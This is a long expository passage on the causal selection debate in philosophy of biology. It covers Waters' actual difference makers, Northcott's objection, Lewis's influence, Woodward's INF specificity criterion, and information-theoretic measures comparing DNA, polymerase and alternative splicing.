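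Weber applied Waters's account to Crick's evidence a year before Waters published the account. In the tobacco mosaic virus experiment, X is the strain that supplied the RNA and Y is the type of coat protein in the new virus. Y matched the strain that supplied the RNA, not the strain that supplied the hybrid particles' coat, so RNA was the actual difference maker for the viral protein. Weber finds Crick's word "specification" no clearer than "information", so translating it into causal terms adds clarity.

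Part (c) causes a difficulty when an intermediate varies. If we skip transcription and ask what makes the difference between a bacterium's proteins, DNA is not *the* actual difference maker, though it seems the natural answer. mRNA varies too, and giving one ribosome the mRNA that another is translating would change the protein it makes, so mRNA is another variable of the kind that (c) rules out.

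Going stage by stage doesn't fully solve this. If we ask about mRNA and protein, DNA is the other variable, and changing it before transcription would change the protein through the mRNA. We could restrict the population to ribosomes that already hold a finished mRNA, so that any change to the DNA comes too late to affect the protein. Even then, the sequence of tRNAs is an intermediate between the mRNA and the protein. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out that each coding sequence corresponds to one sequence of tRNAs, which corresponds to one protein. The order in which tRNAs bind therefore varies from protein to protein, and changing it would change the protein.

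Part (c), taken literally, therefore excludes nearly every cause, because most causes act through a chain of steps that vary along with the cause. The obvious fix is to ignore any Z that lies on the route from X to Y, and any Z that affects Y only through X. DNA and mRNA then both qualify, so it is a little odd to speak of "the" actual difference maker, but Weber already summarises Waters as saying that DNA and mRNA sequence together are *the* actual difference-making cause in bacteria.

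The repair has little downside. If an intermediate also varies for reasons unrelated to X, individuals with the same X will usually have different values of Y, so X will fail (a).

In eukaryotes, splicing factors are actual difference makers alongside DNA, because giving one cell the splicing factors of another would change some of the proteins it makes. Weber also lists RNA polymerases, RNA editing (which changes bases in the RNA after transcription) and processing after translation.

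The case for genes is weaker if we choose a narrower population, such as all the proteins made from one gene in one person's body. Brain cells might leave out a piece of the transcript that liver cells keep, even though the gene is the same in both tissues. If nothing else relevant differs, the splicing factors are *the* actual difference maker, and the gene is only a potential difference maker with respect to its own proteins.

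Waters accepted that splicing factors are actual difference makers, but argued that DNA is still the most causally specific one in eukaryotes, a claim that needs a separate argument about specificity. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* objects to treating such cases as refutations, because the definitions can apply to any kind of variable and genes were only Waters' paradigm example. This is correct about the definitions, but Waters also used them to reply to the parity thesis, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether they pick out only genes.

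### Northcott's objection

In the fly example, whether the allele or the temperature qualifies as an actual difference maker depends entirely on which flies we look at. Someone has to choose the flies, so it is natural to suspect that the answer again depends on our interests. Waters anticipated this objection and replied that it "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". Our interests lead us to ask about wing length rather than appetite, but they don't determine what causes differences in wing length.

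Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, reconstructs the argument with four premises:

1. Given an actual difference in a given population, the facts alone determine what the actual difference maker is.
2. Specifying an actual difference in a population merely specifies an effect.
3. Interests play a part in specifying an effect, but this doesn't make the search for its cause a matter of interests too.
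4. The distinction between actual difference makers and other causes often matches the distinction between "the" cause and the background conditions.

The first three are meant to show that the facts determine which causes are actual difference makers. Together with the fourth, they imply that the parity thesis is often false.

Northcott accepts all of these except the second. On accounts like Woodward's, a causal claim involves a range of values for the cause as well as for the effect. Having one allele rather than another is a cause of eye colour, and having a certain protein later in development rather than lacking it is perhaps a cause too. Woodward's definition treats these two claims alike. The gene becomes the unique actual difference maker only because the population includes flies with the other allele but none without the protein. Choosing the population therefore does more than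 specify the effect, because it also settles which values of the causes we may consider.

The fly stocks above support him more directly than his own example does. The mixed and pure stocks each contain 50 flies with 2.6 mm wings and 50 with 2.3 mm wings, so the effect variable and its variation are the same in both. Yet the actual difference maker is the allele in one stock and the temperature in the other. This couldn't happen if choosing a population only specified an effect.

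Waters could answer that the effect is the difference between *these particular* flies, so the flies are part of the question. That's a reasonable way to talk, but he would be conceding Northcott's point, because picking out these particular flies also picks out their alleles and the rooms they grew up in.

However, Waters is right that a geneticist's interests can determine which population she studies but not what she finds there, a point that the word "pragmatic" tends to obscure. If she wants wing length in the pure stock to be genetic, she still won't find that it is, because every fly in it has the same allele. Northcott agrees but denies that this is new, since any theorist in Mill's tradition could say that the causes are a matter of fact once we have fixed which values they may take. *Causal selection in context* (2025) likewise groups Waters with philosophers who look for properties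 that make some causes more valuable in explanations, and allows that pragmatic interests enter into causal selection on such views in some way.

How much the objection matters depends on how the population came about. To study genes, classical geneticists kept food and temperature steady and bred flies that differed in a single gene, so it's not surprising that a gene turned out to be the actual difference maker. Northcott's objection is strongest in such cases. But a bacterium uses the same ribosomes for all its proteins without anyone arranging it. Nucleic acids make the difference between the proteins in almost any assortment from an ordinary bacterium, so our choice of population hardly affects the answer.

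The answer changes if we look beyond one kind of cell. In the standard genetic code, the codon UGA marks the end of the amino acid chain, but in some mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of eukaryotic cells, it stands for an amino acid. If we pool the proteins made in these mitochondria with those of ordinary cells, differences in tRNA become actual difference makers. This would not trouble Waters, who thought that variation in tRNA matters to biologists if it has existed or is likely to exist.

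Biologists have also created such variation on purpose. In 2000 Peter Schultz's laboratory described engineered tRNAs that insert amino acids of the researchers' choice at a stop codon. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* takes this as a counterexample to Waters' claim about what interests biologists, because the researchers cared about what such tRNAs could do before any existed. The objection does not affect his distinction between the two kinds of cause, since the molecules can be actual difference makers in the laboratory once they exist.

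Waters gives a principled reason to call the match the cause of the fire, or the allele the cause of the difference in eye colour, so such choices are not always capricious. But this doesn't refute the parity thesis, which is that no causal role sets genes apart *in principle*, because the role of actual difference maker passes from the allele to the temperature in another stock.

### Protein synthesis without variation

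Because Y has to vary, Waters' definitions don't apply to a single event of protein synthesis considered alone. Waters thinks that whatever is special about DNA or mRNA is not already there in the single case, though many people would expect it to be. If nucleic acids never varied in sequence and cells always made the same protein, we might see DNA and RNA merely as a scaffold on which the protein is built, and nobody would be inclined to talk about information or programs.

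Stegmann replied in 2012 that real experiments of this kind exist. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is uracil, to a cell extract that could still make proteins. UUU stands for phenylalanine, so poly-U specifies a chain of only phenylalanine. The experiment opened the way to deciphering the genetic code. Within such a trial the RNA sequence doesn't vary, so it isn't an actual difference maker. Yet biologists concluded from the experiment that the RNA determines the protein's amino acid sequence.

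There are two ways to find variation. One is to compare the poly-U trial with trials that used a different RNA or none. Both the RNA and the product then vary across the trials. This seems to be the natural way to read an experiment, since a single test tube would show very little without a comparison.

*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* proposes that the relevant population could be the natural population that the experiment represents, where genes vary, rather than the contents of the test tube. The proposal draws on Waters's statement that biologists care about conditions that are actual "in organisms and their environments (or in the laboratory)".

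This rescues the definition, but if we can choose a population with variation whenever the experiment has none, we can very easily make the gene count as the actual difference maker. Someone could do the same for the loading enzymes by choosing a population in which they vary. This makes Northcott's objection more pressing, because we now need a reason to prefer one population to another, and the definitions don't provide one.

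Weber adds a natural example. Reticulocytes, the precursors of red blood cells, make only haemoglobin. If all of a cell's proteins are the same, nothing makes an actual difference between them, so the mRNA is no more an actual difference maker than the ribosome. But haemoglobin contains two kinds of amino acid chain, which come from different genes, and the mRNA does make the difference between the two kinds. Weber's point holds if we consider just one kind.

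Waters can reply that we understand reticulocytes by comparison with other cells. If every cell were like a reticulocyte, we would have no reason to give genes a special role. But most cells make many proteins, and so did the cells from which the reticulocytes developed. Weber thinks this answer is possible but unsatisfying. The mRNA for haemoglobin seems to do in a reticulocyte exactly what mRNAs do elsewhere, and biologists describe it in the same terms.

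Weber seems to have the stronger argument. A ribosome would translate a different mRNA into a different chain whether or not the cell actually contains one. Someone who says the mRNA determines the sequence is relying on that possibility. If so, *potential* variation has to count. But the loading enzymes could vary too, so the problem is which potential variation counts. Weber limits it to changes that natural processes could produce in a living organism.

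### What "genetic" means in studies of people

The account describes present-day human genetics rather well, whatever its merits for single cells. In *The meaning of "cause" in genetics*, Lynch (2021) distinguishes two kinds of claim that geneticists make. Studies can support claims about what causes a trait in an individual only when a single gene follows a predictable pattern of inheritance and reliably produces the trait. Claims about what causes differences in a population, which include heritability estimates, mostly involve many genes. Lynch thinks the confusion between the two kinds comes partly from the word "gene", which can mean either the Mendelian gene, identified by how a difference is inherited, or the molecular gene, a piece of DNA.

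Kõiv (2023), in *Genetically caused trait is an interactive kind*, shows what goes wrong if we confuse potential with actual difference makers. Most adult speakers of Estonian would not speak it if they had been born with a certain mutation connected with Hutchinson-Gilford syndrome, because they would have died in their teens. On Woodward's definition, then, genes are a cause of speaking Estonian. In this sense they are a cause of every human trait, which is too trivial for a geneticist to report. Geneticists who study the causes of a trait ask whether the genetic differences that exist in some actual population, in its actual circumstances, make a difference to the trait.

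So an allele can be an actual difference maker in one population but not in another with the same genes. Suppose that some people have an allele that gives them a large appetite. Where food is plentiful, they are more often obese than others, and the allele is an actual difference maker for obesity. In a population with the same genes where nobody eats more than they need, nobody becomes obese, so the allele makes no actual difference. Kõiv cites evidence that the heritability of height is higher in richer populations than in poorer ones even where the populations don't differ genetically. On this account, Lewontin's point is part of what it means for a trait to have genetic causes.

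Kõiv concludes that telling people a trait is genetic can change how far it is genetic. In a hypothetical group of eight people, four have a large-appetite allele and four have a small-appetite one. At first, two of those with the large-appetite allele are obese, while the other two hold back and aren't, so the allele accounts for only some of the differences in obesity. Then everyone hears that obesity is genetic, decides there's no point in resisting, and eats as much as they like. The people with small appetites hardly change, but the two who had been holding back become obese. All four people with the large-appetite allele are now obese and the other four aren't, so the allele accounts for all the differences.

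Kõiv's evidence that people react in this way includes an experiment by Dar-Nimrod and colleagues. Participants read about an "obesity gene", about the influence of social networks on obesity, or about something neutral. They then evaluated cookies in what they took to be a study of food preferences. Those who had read about the gene ate more cookies than either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. This is suggestive, but eating a few extra cookies in one session is very different from becoming obese. Kõiv calls the feedback loop hypothetical and accepts that other influences can outweigh such beliefs about genes.

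A more serious objection again concerns the varying intermediate. Among the two who gained weight and the four with small appetites, differences in calorie intake also account for all the differences in obesity. If those two had eaten as little as the others, all six would have stayed thin. So why say that the allele, rather than eating, caused the new differences?

Kõiv replies that geneticists routinely treat appetite and eating as routes by which genes act. Many studies do this, but Lynch describes a technique, Mendelian randomisation, that uses the same kind of causal chain to study the effects of the environment instead. Researchers take genetic differences known to influence people's exposure to an environmental factor, which in this example would be calories, and use them to test whether that factor affects a trait.

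Another reply is to ask what brings the person into contact with the environment. If people with the allele seek out food because of their own appetite, many philosophers count the result as genetic. If other people treat them differently because of some trait, it counts as environmental. Lynch and Bourrat, in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, reject this division and count the differences as genetic in both cases, as long as they begin with genetic variation. By that rule, the income differences in Lewontin's example would be genetic, even though they result from employers discriminating by skin colour.

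Waters' definitions don't favour any of these answers over the others. With part (c) repaired as above, the allele and the calorie intake are both actual difference makers for the new differences, because one acts through the other. Kõiv suspects that there may be no fact of the matter about which should be credited with the differences. If that's right, a geneticist's choice between the two reflects her field's conventions or what she hopes to change. Waters had wanted to keep such reasons out of the selection of causes.

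The loop can also run the other way. In Kõiv's last example, people learn that an allele greatly raises the risk of a disease, but that a strict way of life prevents it. Most don't know whether they have the allele, so everyone adopts this way of life out of fear. Nobody falls ill any more, and the allele stops being an actual difference maker for the disease, although just as many people carry it as before.

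## Causal specificity from Lewis to Woodward, 2000 to 2010

Waters relied on causal specificity to rank DNA above splicing factors in eukaryotes, since a great many different DNA sequences lead to a great many different products. He took the idea from David Lewis, who had used it for another purpose.

### Lewis on influence

Lewis had long defended a counterfactual theory of causation. In its simplest form, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. This version fails when a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw clearly causes the bottle to shatter. But the shattering doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

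Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, rejects the possible reply that a slightly later shattering would have been a different event, because people normally accept that the same event might have happened a little later or in a slightly different way. Letting tiny differences count also turns almost everything into a cause. A distant planet, for example, pulls weakly on Suzy's rock and so makes a minute difference to how the bottle breaks.

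Lewis now proposed considering a range of changes to C, not just its absence. An "alteration" of an event is a precisely specified way in which that event, or one much like it, could occur. C influences E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. If Suzy throws a heavier rock or aims at the neck of the bottle, the bottle breaks differently, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw make almost no difference to how it breaks.

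In another of his examples, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. If only one of them had shouted, the soldiers would still have advanced. The major's order is nevertheless the cause, because the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!" but would have ignored the same order from the sergeant.

Influence comes in degrees, depending on how many alterations of C there are, how varied they are, and how much the resulting alterations of E differ. Lewis concluded that one thing can be more of a cause of an effect than another, but he was trying to say what causation is, not which causes to single out. *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic 2025) describes the influence theory as concerned with a "non-discriminatory" notion of cause.

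Waters and Woodward already had a definition of causation in terms of interventions, so they could use influence to compare causes rather than to define causation. This makes their position easier to defend, because a case of causation without influence refutes a definition based on influence but not a ranking. For example, a simple on/off cause is awkward for a definition that requires a substantial range of alterations, but a ranking can include it as a cause with low specificity.

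### Weber's proposal and Woodward's objection

Weber applied the idea to Crick's central dogma in 2006. Read as claims about *the* actual difference maker, Crick's principles hold in bacteria, but in eukaryotes only where the cell doesn't edit the mRNA or modify the finished protein. Specificity offered a way to say what is special about nucleic acids in the remaining cases.

Suppose X can take the values x₁, x₂, … xₙ, Y can take the values y₁, y₂, … yₙ, and a function pairs each xᵢ with yᵢ. If the pairing still holds when someone intervenes on X, then X is a specific cause of Y. Weber concluded that specificity is "nothing but" invariance for two sets of discrete variables (those with separate values, such as the bases in a sequence). He saw no principled way to set a minimum for n, so he treated specificity as a matter of degree.

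He then ranked the parts of a eukaryotic cell:

- RNA polymerases come low on the scale. There are typically three of them, and for any given gene there are only two outcomes, since a polymerase either transcribes it or doesn't.
- Splicing factors are more specific, because a cell can make a considerable variety of proteins from one gene depending on which factors are present.
- Chemical marks on DNA and histones, which affect how actively the cell transcribes its genes, are perhaps the most specific factors other than nucleic acids.
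- DNA and RNA sequences are far more specific than any of these.

Woodward found the paper illuminating but disagreed that specificity is a kind of invariance. A relationship between discrete variables can be invariant even if each variable has only two values, or if many values of the cause lead to the same value of the effect. For example, pressing a well-wired light switch reliably turns the light on or off but gives no finer control.

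Part of this objection does not apply to Weber's definition, which pairs each value of X with its own value of Y. But Woodward is right that whether a relationship survives changes (invariance) is different from how many distinctions it preserves (specificity). Weber's ranking depends on the number of values, which invariance does not determine. Weber later used Woodward's definition instead.

### The dial and the switch

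Woodward published that definition in 2010 and illustrated it with a radio. The on/off switch controls whether the radio plays, while the tuning dial controls which station it plays, with a different result at each position. Both are causes of what the listener hears, but only the dial gives fine-grained control.

His condition for being like the dial is INF, a name that recalls Lewis's "influence". As Weber quotes it, C is a specific cause of E to the extent that:

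1. C and E each have many possible states.
2. The same state of C always leads to the same state of E, or nearly always.
3. Not too many states of C lead to the same state of E.
4. Most states of E result from some state of C.
5. The pattern tells us what would happen to E under interventions on C.
6. When and where the states of E occur depends on when and where the states of C occur.

Part 2 says that the mapping from C to E is a function, or close to one. A function is injective if no two states of C lead to the same state of E, which is the ideal behind part 3. It is surjective if every state of E results from at least one state of C, the ideal behind part 4. A bijective function is both, so it pairs the states off exactly. Imaginary radios with four dial positions illustrate the possibilities:

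| Kind of mapping | Stations on air | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijective | A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
| Injective, not surjective | A, B, C, D, E | A | B | C | D |
| Surjective, not injective | A, B, C | A | A | B | C |
| Not a function | A, B, C, D | A or B | B | C | D |

Woodward doesn't require a perfect bijection, so a radio with one unreachable station or one redundant position can still come close to the ideal. But if position 1 gives station A on some days and station B on others, the listener can't use that position to choose between them.

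The switch would count as highly specific if only the shape of the mapping mattered. If the effect is "sound or silence", its two positions map one-to-one onto the two outcomes, which makes the mapping a bijection. Its specificity is low only because there are so few states. Weber therefore distinguishes two ways causes can differ in specificity, by the number of states the mapping connects and by how close the mapping is to a bijection. INF gives no rule for weighing one against the other, so it doesn't settle whether a dial with a hundred positions, two for each of fifty stations, is more specific than a dial with sixty positions and sixty stations. Later attempts to measure specificity in bits put both on one scale.

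Woodward also replaced Lewis's events with variables and dropped the requirement that the alterations be "not too distant". A change from one DNA sequence to a completely different one therefore counts as much as a change of a single base.

In 2006 Weber excluded environmental factors from his ranking because they usually aren't discrete variables. That seems to be the wrong reason, since an old-fashioned tuning dial also turns continuously. Woodward allows continuous variables, although counting states doesn't work for them because they have infinitely many. The better reason for ranking temperature low is that it hardly affects the order of amino acids. This reason applies only to that effect, since temperature can be a fairly specific cause of height, as it was for the plants in the earlier example.

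### Other things that "specific" can mean

Biologists also call a cause specific when it has only one effect of a certain kind and, ideally, that effect has only one cause. Woodward treats this as a second sense of the word. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill had something like it in mind when he noted that nickel refiners had high rates of lung and nose cancer but not of other cancers. Smoking is much less specific in this sense because it contributes to many diseases.

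A cause can be specific in one sense but not the other. An enzyme that loads one amino acid onto its tRNA is highly specific in the one-cause-one-effect sense, but that doesn't mean it has many possible states, each with a different effect. A gene whose sequence can vary in many ways can satisfy INF with respect to its protein, yet it may affect many traits.

Woodward distinguished both senses of specificity from stability, which is how well a causal relationship holds up when background conditions change. Stability is the part of invariance that concerns these conditions, and it is close to what Woodward (2006) had discussed as sensitivity. Shooting someone through the heart causes death in almost any circumstances, so the relationship is very stable, but it is no more specific than a switch. A dial that works only in dry weather is specific but unstable. The link between Samantha's genes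 and her literacy is also very unstable.

Proportionality means describing a cause at the right level of detail. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a scarlet card and pecks. "Scarlet" is too specific an explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, because it wouldn't have pecked at blue. "Red" is proportional because the pigeon pecks at red cards of any shade and not at cards of other colours.

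Proportionality and INF overlap, since both concern how changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect. But a proportional cause can be a mere switch. "Red or not red" has only two states, yet it is perfectly proportional to "peck or no peck."

Woodward could therefore ask several separate questions about a cause, where participants in the parity debate had often asked only whether genes are special. He thought the answers mattered in biology because stable and specific causes offer better control over their effects, but he explicitly declined to claim that such causes are always more important or more worth studying. One can use INF to describe a difference between DNA and polymerase, but anyone who wants to privilege DNA on that basis must also argue that explanations should identify causes that offer fine control.

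### From DNA to protein, stage by stage

In his 2017 paper, Weber used INF to examine each step in the making of a protein. The variables are the sequences of the molecules, and the question at every stage is how changes in one sequence would affect the next:

| Stage | Mapping | Satisfies INF? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA → DNA (copying) | Bijective | Yes |
| DNA → RNA in bacteria | Bijective | Yes |
| RNA → DNA (as in some tumour viruses) | Bijective | Yes |
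| DNA → primary transcript in eukaryotes | Bijective | Yes |
| Primary transcript → mRNA in eukaryotes | Not a function | No |
| Retained parts of the transcript → parts of the protein | Surjective, not injective | Yes |
| mRNA → protein | Surjective, not injective | Yes |

The last two rows cover only molecules that the cell doesn't edit or modify further.

The bijective stages all rely on base pairing, so different templates give different copies and every possible copy has a template. Occasional copying errors make the mapping slightly imperfect, which INF allows.

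The mapping from mRNA to protein is many-to-one because most amino acids have more than one codon. Leucine has six, while methionine has one. The mapping is still surjective, because every amino acid sequence has at least one mRNA that would produce it.

Because of this redundancy, there are about 10¹⁷⁸ ways to string together a hundred amino-acid codons but only about 10¹³⁰ chains of a hundred amino acids, so on average about 10⁴⁸ mRNA sequences lead to each protein. That seems too many to satisfy "not too many" if the phrase refers to an absolute number. But it is a tiny share of all the possible mRNAs, and an mRNA still determines exactly which protein the ribosome makes, so INF works better if part 3 is about proportions.

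The step from primary transcript to mRNA fails instead because different cells can splice the same transcript differently, so one state of the cause goes with several states of the effect. This is like the radio whose first position gives A on some days and B on others. Weber adds that the relationship isn't really a candidate for INF, because the retained pieces of the transcript *are* the mRNA and a cause has to be distinct from its effect.

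That second point seems a less convincing reason to set splicing aside. The pieces may be the same before and after splicing, but splicing factors help determine which of them end up in the mRNA. Woodward allowed that a combination of causes can be more specific than any one of them, and the transcript and splicing factors together come much closer to fixing the mRNA than the transcript does alone.

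The table also depends on which background conditions stay the same. The mapping from mRNA to protein is a function only as long as the tRNAs and their loading enzymes follow the same code. If the splicing factors were held constant, the mapping from transcript to mRNA would also be a function, or close to one. The two stages differ in the table because splicing factors vary between the cells of one body, while the code almost never does. Actual variation, which was Waters' criterion, therefore affects the results even though it isn't part of INF.

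INF still improves on mutual information as an account of what Crick meant, because it has a direction. Changing an mRNA would change the protein made from it, but changing the protein would not change the mRNA. Weber thinks the central dogma holds in this form, even in eukaryotes, because the retained parts of a transcript map onto the corresponding parts of the protein.

### DNA compared with splicing factors

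Accounts differ on how much Waters claimed for DNA in eukaryotes. In 2006 Weber read him as saying that DNA is the *only* specific actual difference maker for a cell's proteins, and pointed out in reply that splicing factors have some specificity too. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* mentions later critics who read him the same way and warns that some objections to his view do not apply to it. According to *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity*, he claimed only that DNA is *more* specific. Woodward also noted that Waters counted splicing factors among the specific causes of mature RNA. Only the weaker claim is worth discussing, since the stronger one is false on any reading of INF.

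The weaker claim rests on comparing how many different proteins each cause can produce. Weber grants that alternative splicing can produce several hundred from some genes. But changes to the DNA could produce about 10¹³⁰, even for a protein of only a hundred amino acids. By this measure, DNA is far more specific than splicing.

Nearly all of those proteins have never existed, so the result depends on counting possible proteins as well as actual ones. When one person's body makes different proteins from the same gene, the splicing factors may be the only actual difference makers. If we count the proteins that changes to the DNA would produce, the DNA accounts for more of the differences than the splicing factors do.

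A good reason to count unrealised states is that Lewis defined influence by what would have happened if C had been different, so a tuning dial has influence even if nobody ever turns it. But Waters had used *actual* variation to exclude ribosomes and loading enzymes. His combined view uses actual variation to decide which causes qualify and possible variation to rank them. The two steps are consistent, but he would have to explain why possibilities that don't count in the first step matter so much in the second.

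It is also unclear how far the possibilities extend. If they include any DNA sequence we can imagine, they may also include any splicing factor. If a transcript repeated ACGU 300 times, and splicing factors could keep any one base from each group of four, they could produce every possible mRNA of 300 bases, and therefore every chain of a hundred amino acids, without any change to the DNA. No known cell splices like this, which is surely why the example seems irrelevant, but INF has no clause that excludes it. The same problem arises with tRNAs, which could in principle be varied to make any protein from a fixed mRNA. Weber used them to argue that INF is too permissive.

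### A difference of degree

If specificity is the right measure, the cell does not divide strictly into information and machinery, but its parts are not all causally alike either. Weber suggested replacing the all-or-nothing property with a scale, and called this a middle ground.

The scale applies to a gene's causal roles rather than to the gene itself. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, takes up Woodward's suggestion that specificity can separate "instructive" causes, which shape an outcome, from "permissive" ones, which only allow or trigger it. A single protein can act as a switch for forming a whole body part, as seems to be the case with the fruit fly's master control gene, *eyeless*. The gene's sequence is a highly specific cause of its protein, but the presence of that protein seems to work more like a switch for making an eye. INF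 doesn't measure how much happens once the switch is on.

The huge numbers for DNA concern only the order of amino acids, and specificity for proteins does not guarantee specificity for traits. Lewis pointed out that influence can fail to pass along a chain. In his example, a neuroscientist monitors Jones's brain and will take control if he is about to do something she doesn't want. Changing Jones's initial brain state would change whether she steps in, and what happens at that point affects what he does. Yet he behaves as she wants whatever his initial state. Similarly, a changed base may alter the mRNA but not the protein, and a changed amino acid may alter the protein but not the organism's height or health.

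This is strictly compatible with the parity thesis, because DNA's high position on a scale that other factors share is not a difference *in principle*. But it no longer follows that biologists emphasise DNA only out of habit or interest. Someone who wants to know why a cell makes one amino acid sequence rather than another has a good reason to look at the nucleic acids first, as long as we count only possible changes that matter in biology.

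## Measuring specificity in bits, from 2015

Griffiths had argued since 1994 that Shannon's theory gives genes no special status, because source and channel can switch roles. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues, 2015) used the same theory to measure how specific a cause is. Until then, philosophers had mostly compared causes by counting their possible states.

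### From entropy to SPEC

Entropy depends on probabilities as well as on the number of possibilities. With n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n, which is the most that n possibilities can have. A fair coin has 1 bit, but a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy is

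h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 0 if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and it peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5.

Conditional entropy, H(E|C), is the average uncertainty about E that remains once C is known. To calculate it, we find the entropy of E for each value of C, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of that value. For example, a radio's first dial position might give station A half the time and B the other half, while positions 2, 3 and 4 always give B, C and D. If all four positions are equally likely, the stations have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4, so H(E) is 1.91 bits. Once the position is known, 1 bit of uncertainty remains at position 1 and none at the others, so H(E|C) is 0.25 bits. The mutual information is H(E) minus H(E|C), or 1.66 bits.

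Griffiths and his colleagues define the specificity of a cause C for an effect E, or SPEC, as

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ).

The hat, which comes from Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets the value of C by intervention instead of just observing it. Both entropies describe the results of an imaginary experiment in which a researcher repeatedly sets C at random, with a chosen probability for each value, and records E each time. SPEC is the number of bits by which knowing the value set for C reduces uncertainty about E. Bourrat (2019) says in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that Korb and colleagues had arrived at the same measure independently in 2011.

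The barometer example shows why the hat matters. Suppose storms occur on half of all days, and the reading is low on exactly those days. The reading then carries 1 bit of ordinary mutual information about the weather. But if someone sets the needle by tossing a coin, its position carries no information about the weather, so SPEC is zero.

The hat also gives SPEC a direction, which ordinary mutual information lacks. If we change a cell's DNA, the RNA made from it changes, so DNA has some specificity for RNA. If we instead inject RNA with a sequence we chose, the DNA normally doesn't change, so RNA has no specificity for DNA. (It would have some in a cell with one of the tumour viruses that copy RNA into DNA.) Within either experiment the arithmetic is still symmetric, since knowing the setting or the result reduces our uncertainty about the other by the same amount. The direction therefore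 comes from Woodward's interventions, and Shannon's theory supplies only the units.

SPEC can be used to make the comparison that INF left open. A dial with a hundred positions, two for each of fifty stations, has a specificity of log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. A dial with sixty positions and sixty stations is slightly more specific, at log₂ 60 = 5.91 bits. Among the four-position radios, the one with a different station at each position has a specificity of 2 bits, the unreliable one 1.66, and the one with two positions for station A 1.5.

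The measure doesn't match INF perfectly. Woodward also asked that most states of the effect result from some state of the cause, but a radio that can't reach a fifth station still scores 2 bits, because a station that never plays adds nothing to the entropy.

### Polymerase against DNA

Griffiths and colleagues tried the measure on a simple model of transcription. The model has four equally likely DNA sequences, each of which produces a different RNA, and a polymerase that is either present or absent. Without the polymerase, there is no RNA.

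Suppose the polymerase is present with probability p, independently of the DNA. There are then two things to be uncertain about. One is whether there is any RNA, which accounts for h(p) bits. The other is which RNA it is, which accounts for 2 bits whenever there is any, and so for 2p bits on average. The total is

H(RNA) = h(p) + 2p.

If we set the DNA, we know which RNA the cell will make if it makes any, but h(p) bits of uncertainty remain about whether it will. DNA therefore carries 2p bits. If we set the polymerase, we know whether the cell will make RNA but not which RNA, so 2p bits of uncertainty remain and polymerase carries h(p) bits.

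The basic example in *Measuring Causal Specificity* has p = 0.5. The other rows extend it to invented values of p:

| Probability that polymerase is present | DNA | Polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

When the probability p that polymerase is present is 0.5, polymerase and the DNA sequence are equally specific. When polymerase is rare, it is the more specific cause, because there is usually no RNA for the DNA sequence to affect. When polymerase is always present, it carries no information. The causal relationships are the same in all four rows, and only the probabilities differ. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined until we choose a probability distribution over its states.

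The tie at p = 0.5 also depends on there being only four sequences. If every sequence of 1,000 bases is possible and equally likely, DNA carries 2,000p bits, which is still 200 bits at p = 0.1. The presence of polymerase can never carry more than 1 bit, so it carries more information than DNA only if polymerase is almost never there or the DNA hardly varies. The second condition matters more because it often holds. All the cells in a body have nearly the same genes, so the DNA of a single gene carries almost no information across those cells, however many other sequences it might have had.

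### Which variation to count

The name INF now also covers specificity measured over all possible states of a cause, usually treated as equally likely. Nucleic acids score very highly on this measure. If each of the 61 codons that code for amino acids is equally likely, a codon carries 4.14 bits about its amino acid, and an mRNA for a hundred amino acids carries about 414 bits about the protein.

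SAD, which Waters' work inspired, measures specificity over the variation that actually occurs in a population. REL measures it over the possible variation that someone judges relevant. For Weber, this is the variation that biologically normal interventions could produce.

Griffiths and colleagues used SAD to compare DNA with alternative splicing. Their most striking case is the fruit fly gene *DSCAM*, whose protein sits on the surface of cells, mainly neurons, and seems to help them interact. The gene contains so many alternative segments that splicing can produce 38,016 variants. If these are equally likely, the SAD for splicing is log₂ 38,016 = 15.2 bits. The neurons in a single fly's brain, which are the population here, all have the same version of the gene, so the SAD for DNA is zero.

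Their other two cases compare transcripts from more than one gene, so the DNA variable is which gene the transcript comes from:

| Transcripts | Genes | Splice variants per gene | DNA | Splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly *DSCAM* | 1 | 38,016 | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Human counterparts of *DSCAM* | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules | about 100 | about 150 | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

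Splicing is ahead in all three. This is a problem for anyone who ranks DNA first for its specificity, because the variant counts come from real organisms, not from imaginary splicing factors.

Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects to how Griffiths and colleagues calculated the figures. SAD is supposed to use the probabilities found in an actual population, but they had no data on the real frequencies of splice variants and assumed that all variants were equally common, which is very unlikely. If a few variants are far more abundant than the rest, splicing carries less information than the table suggests.

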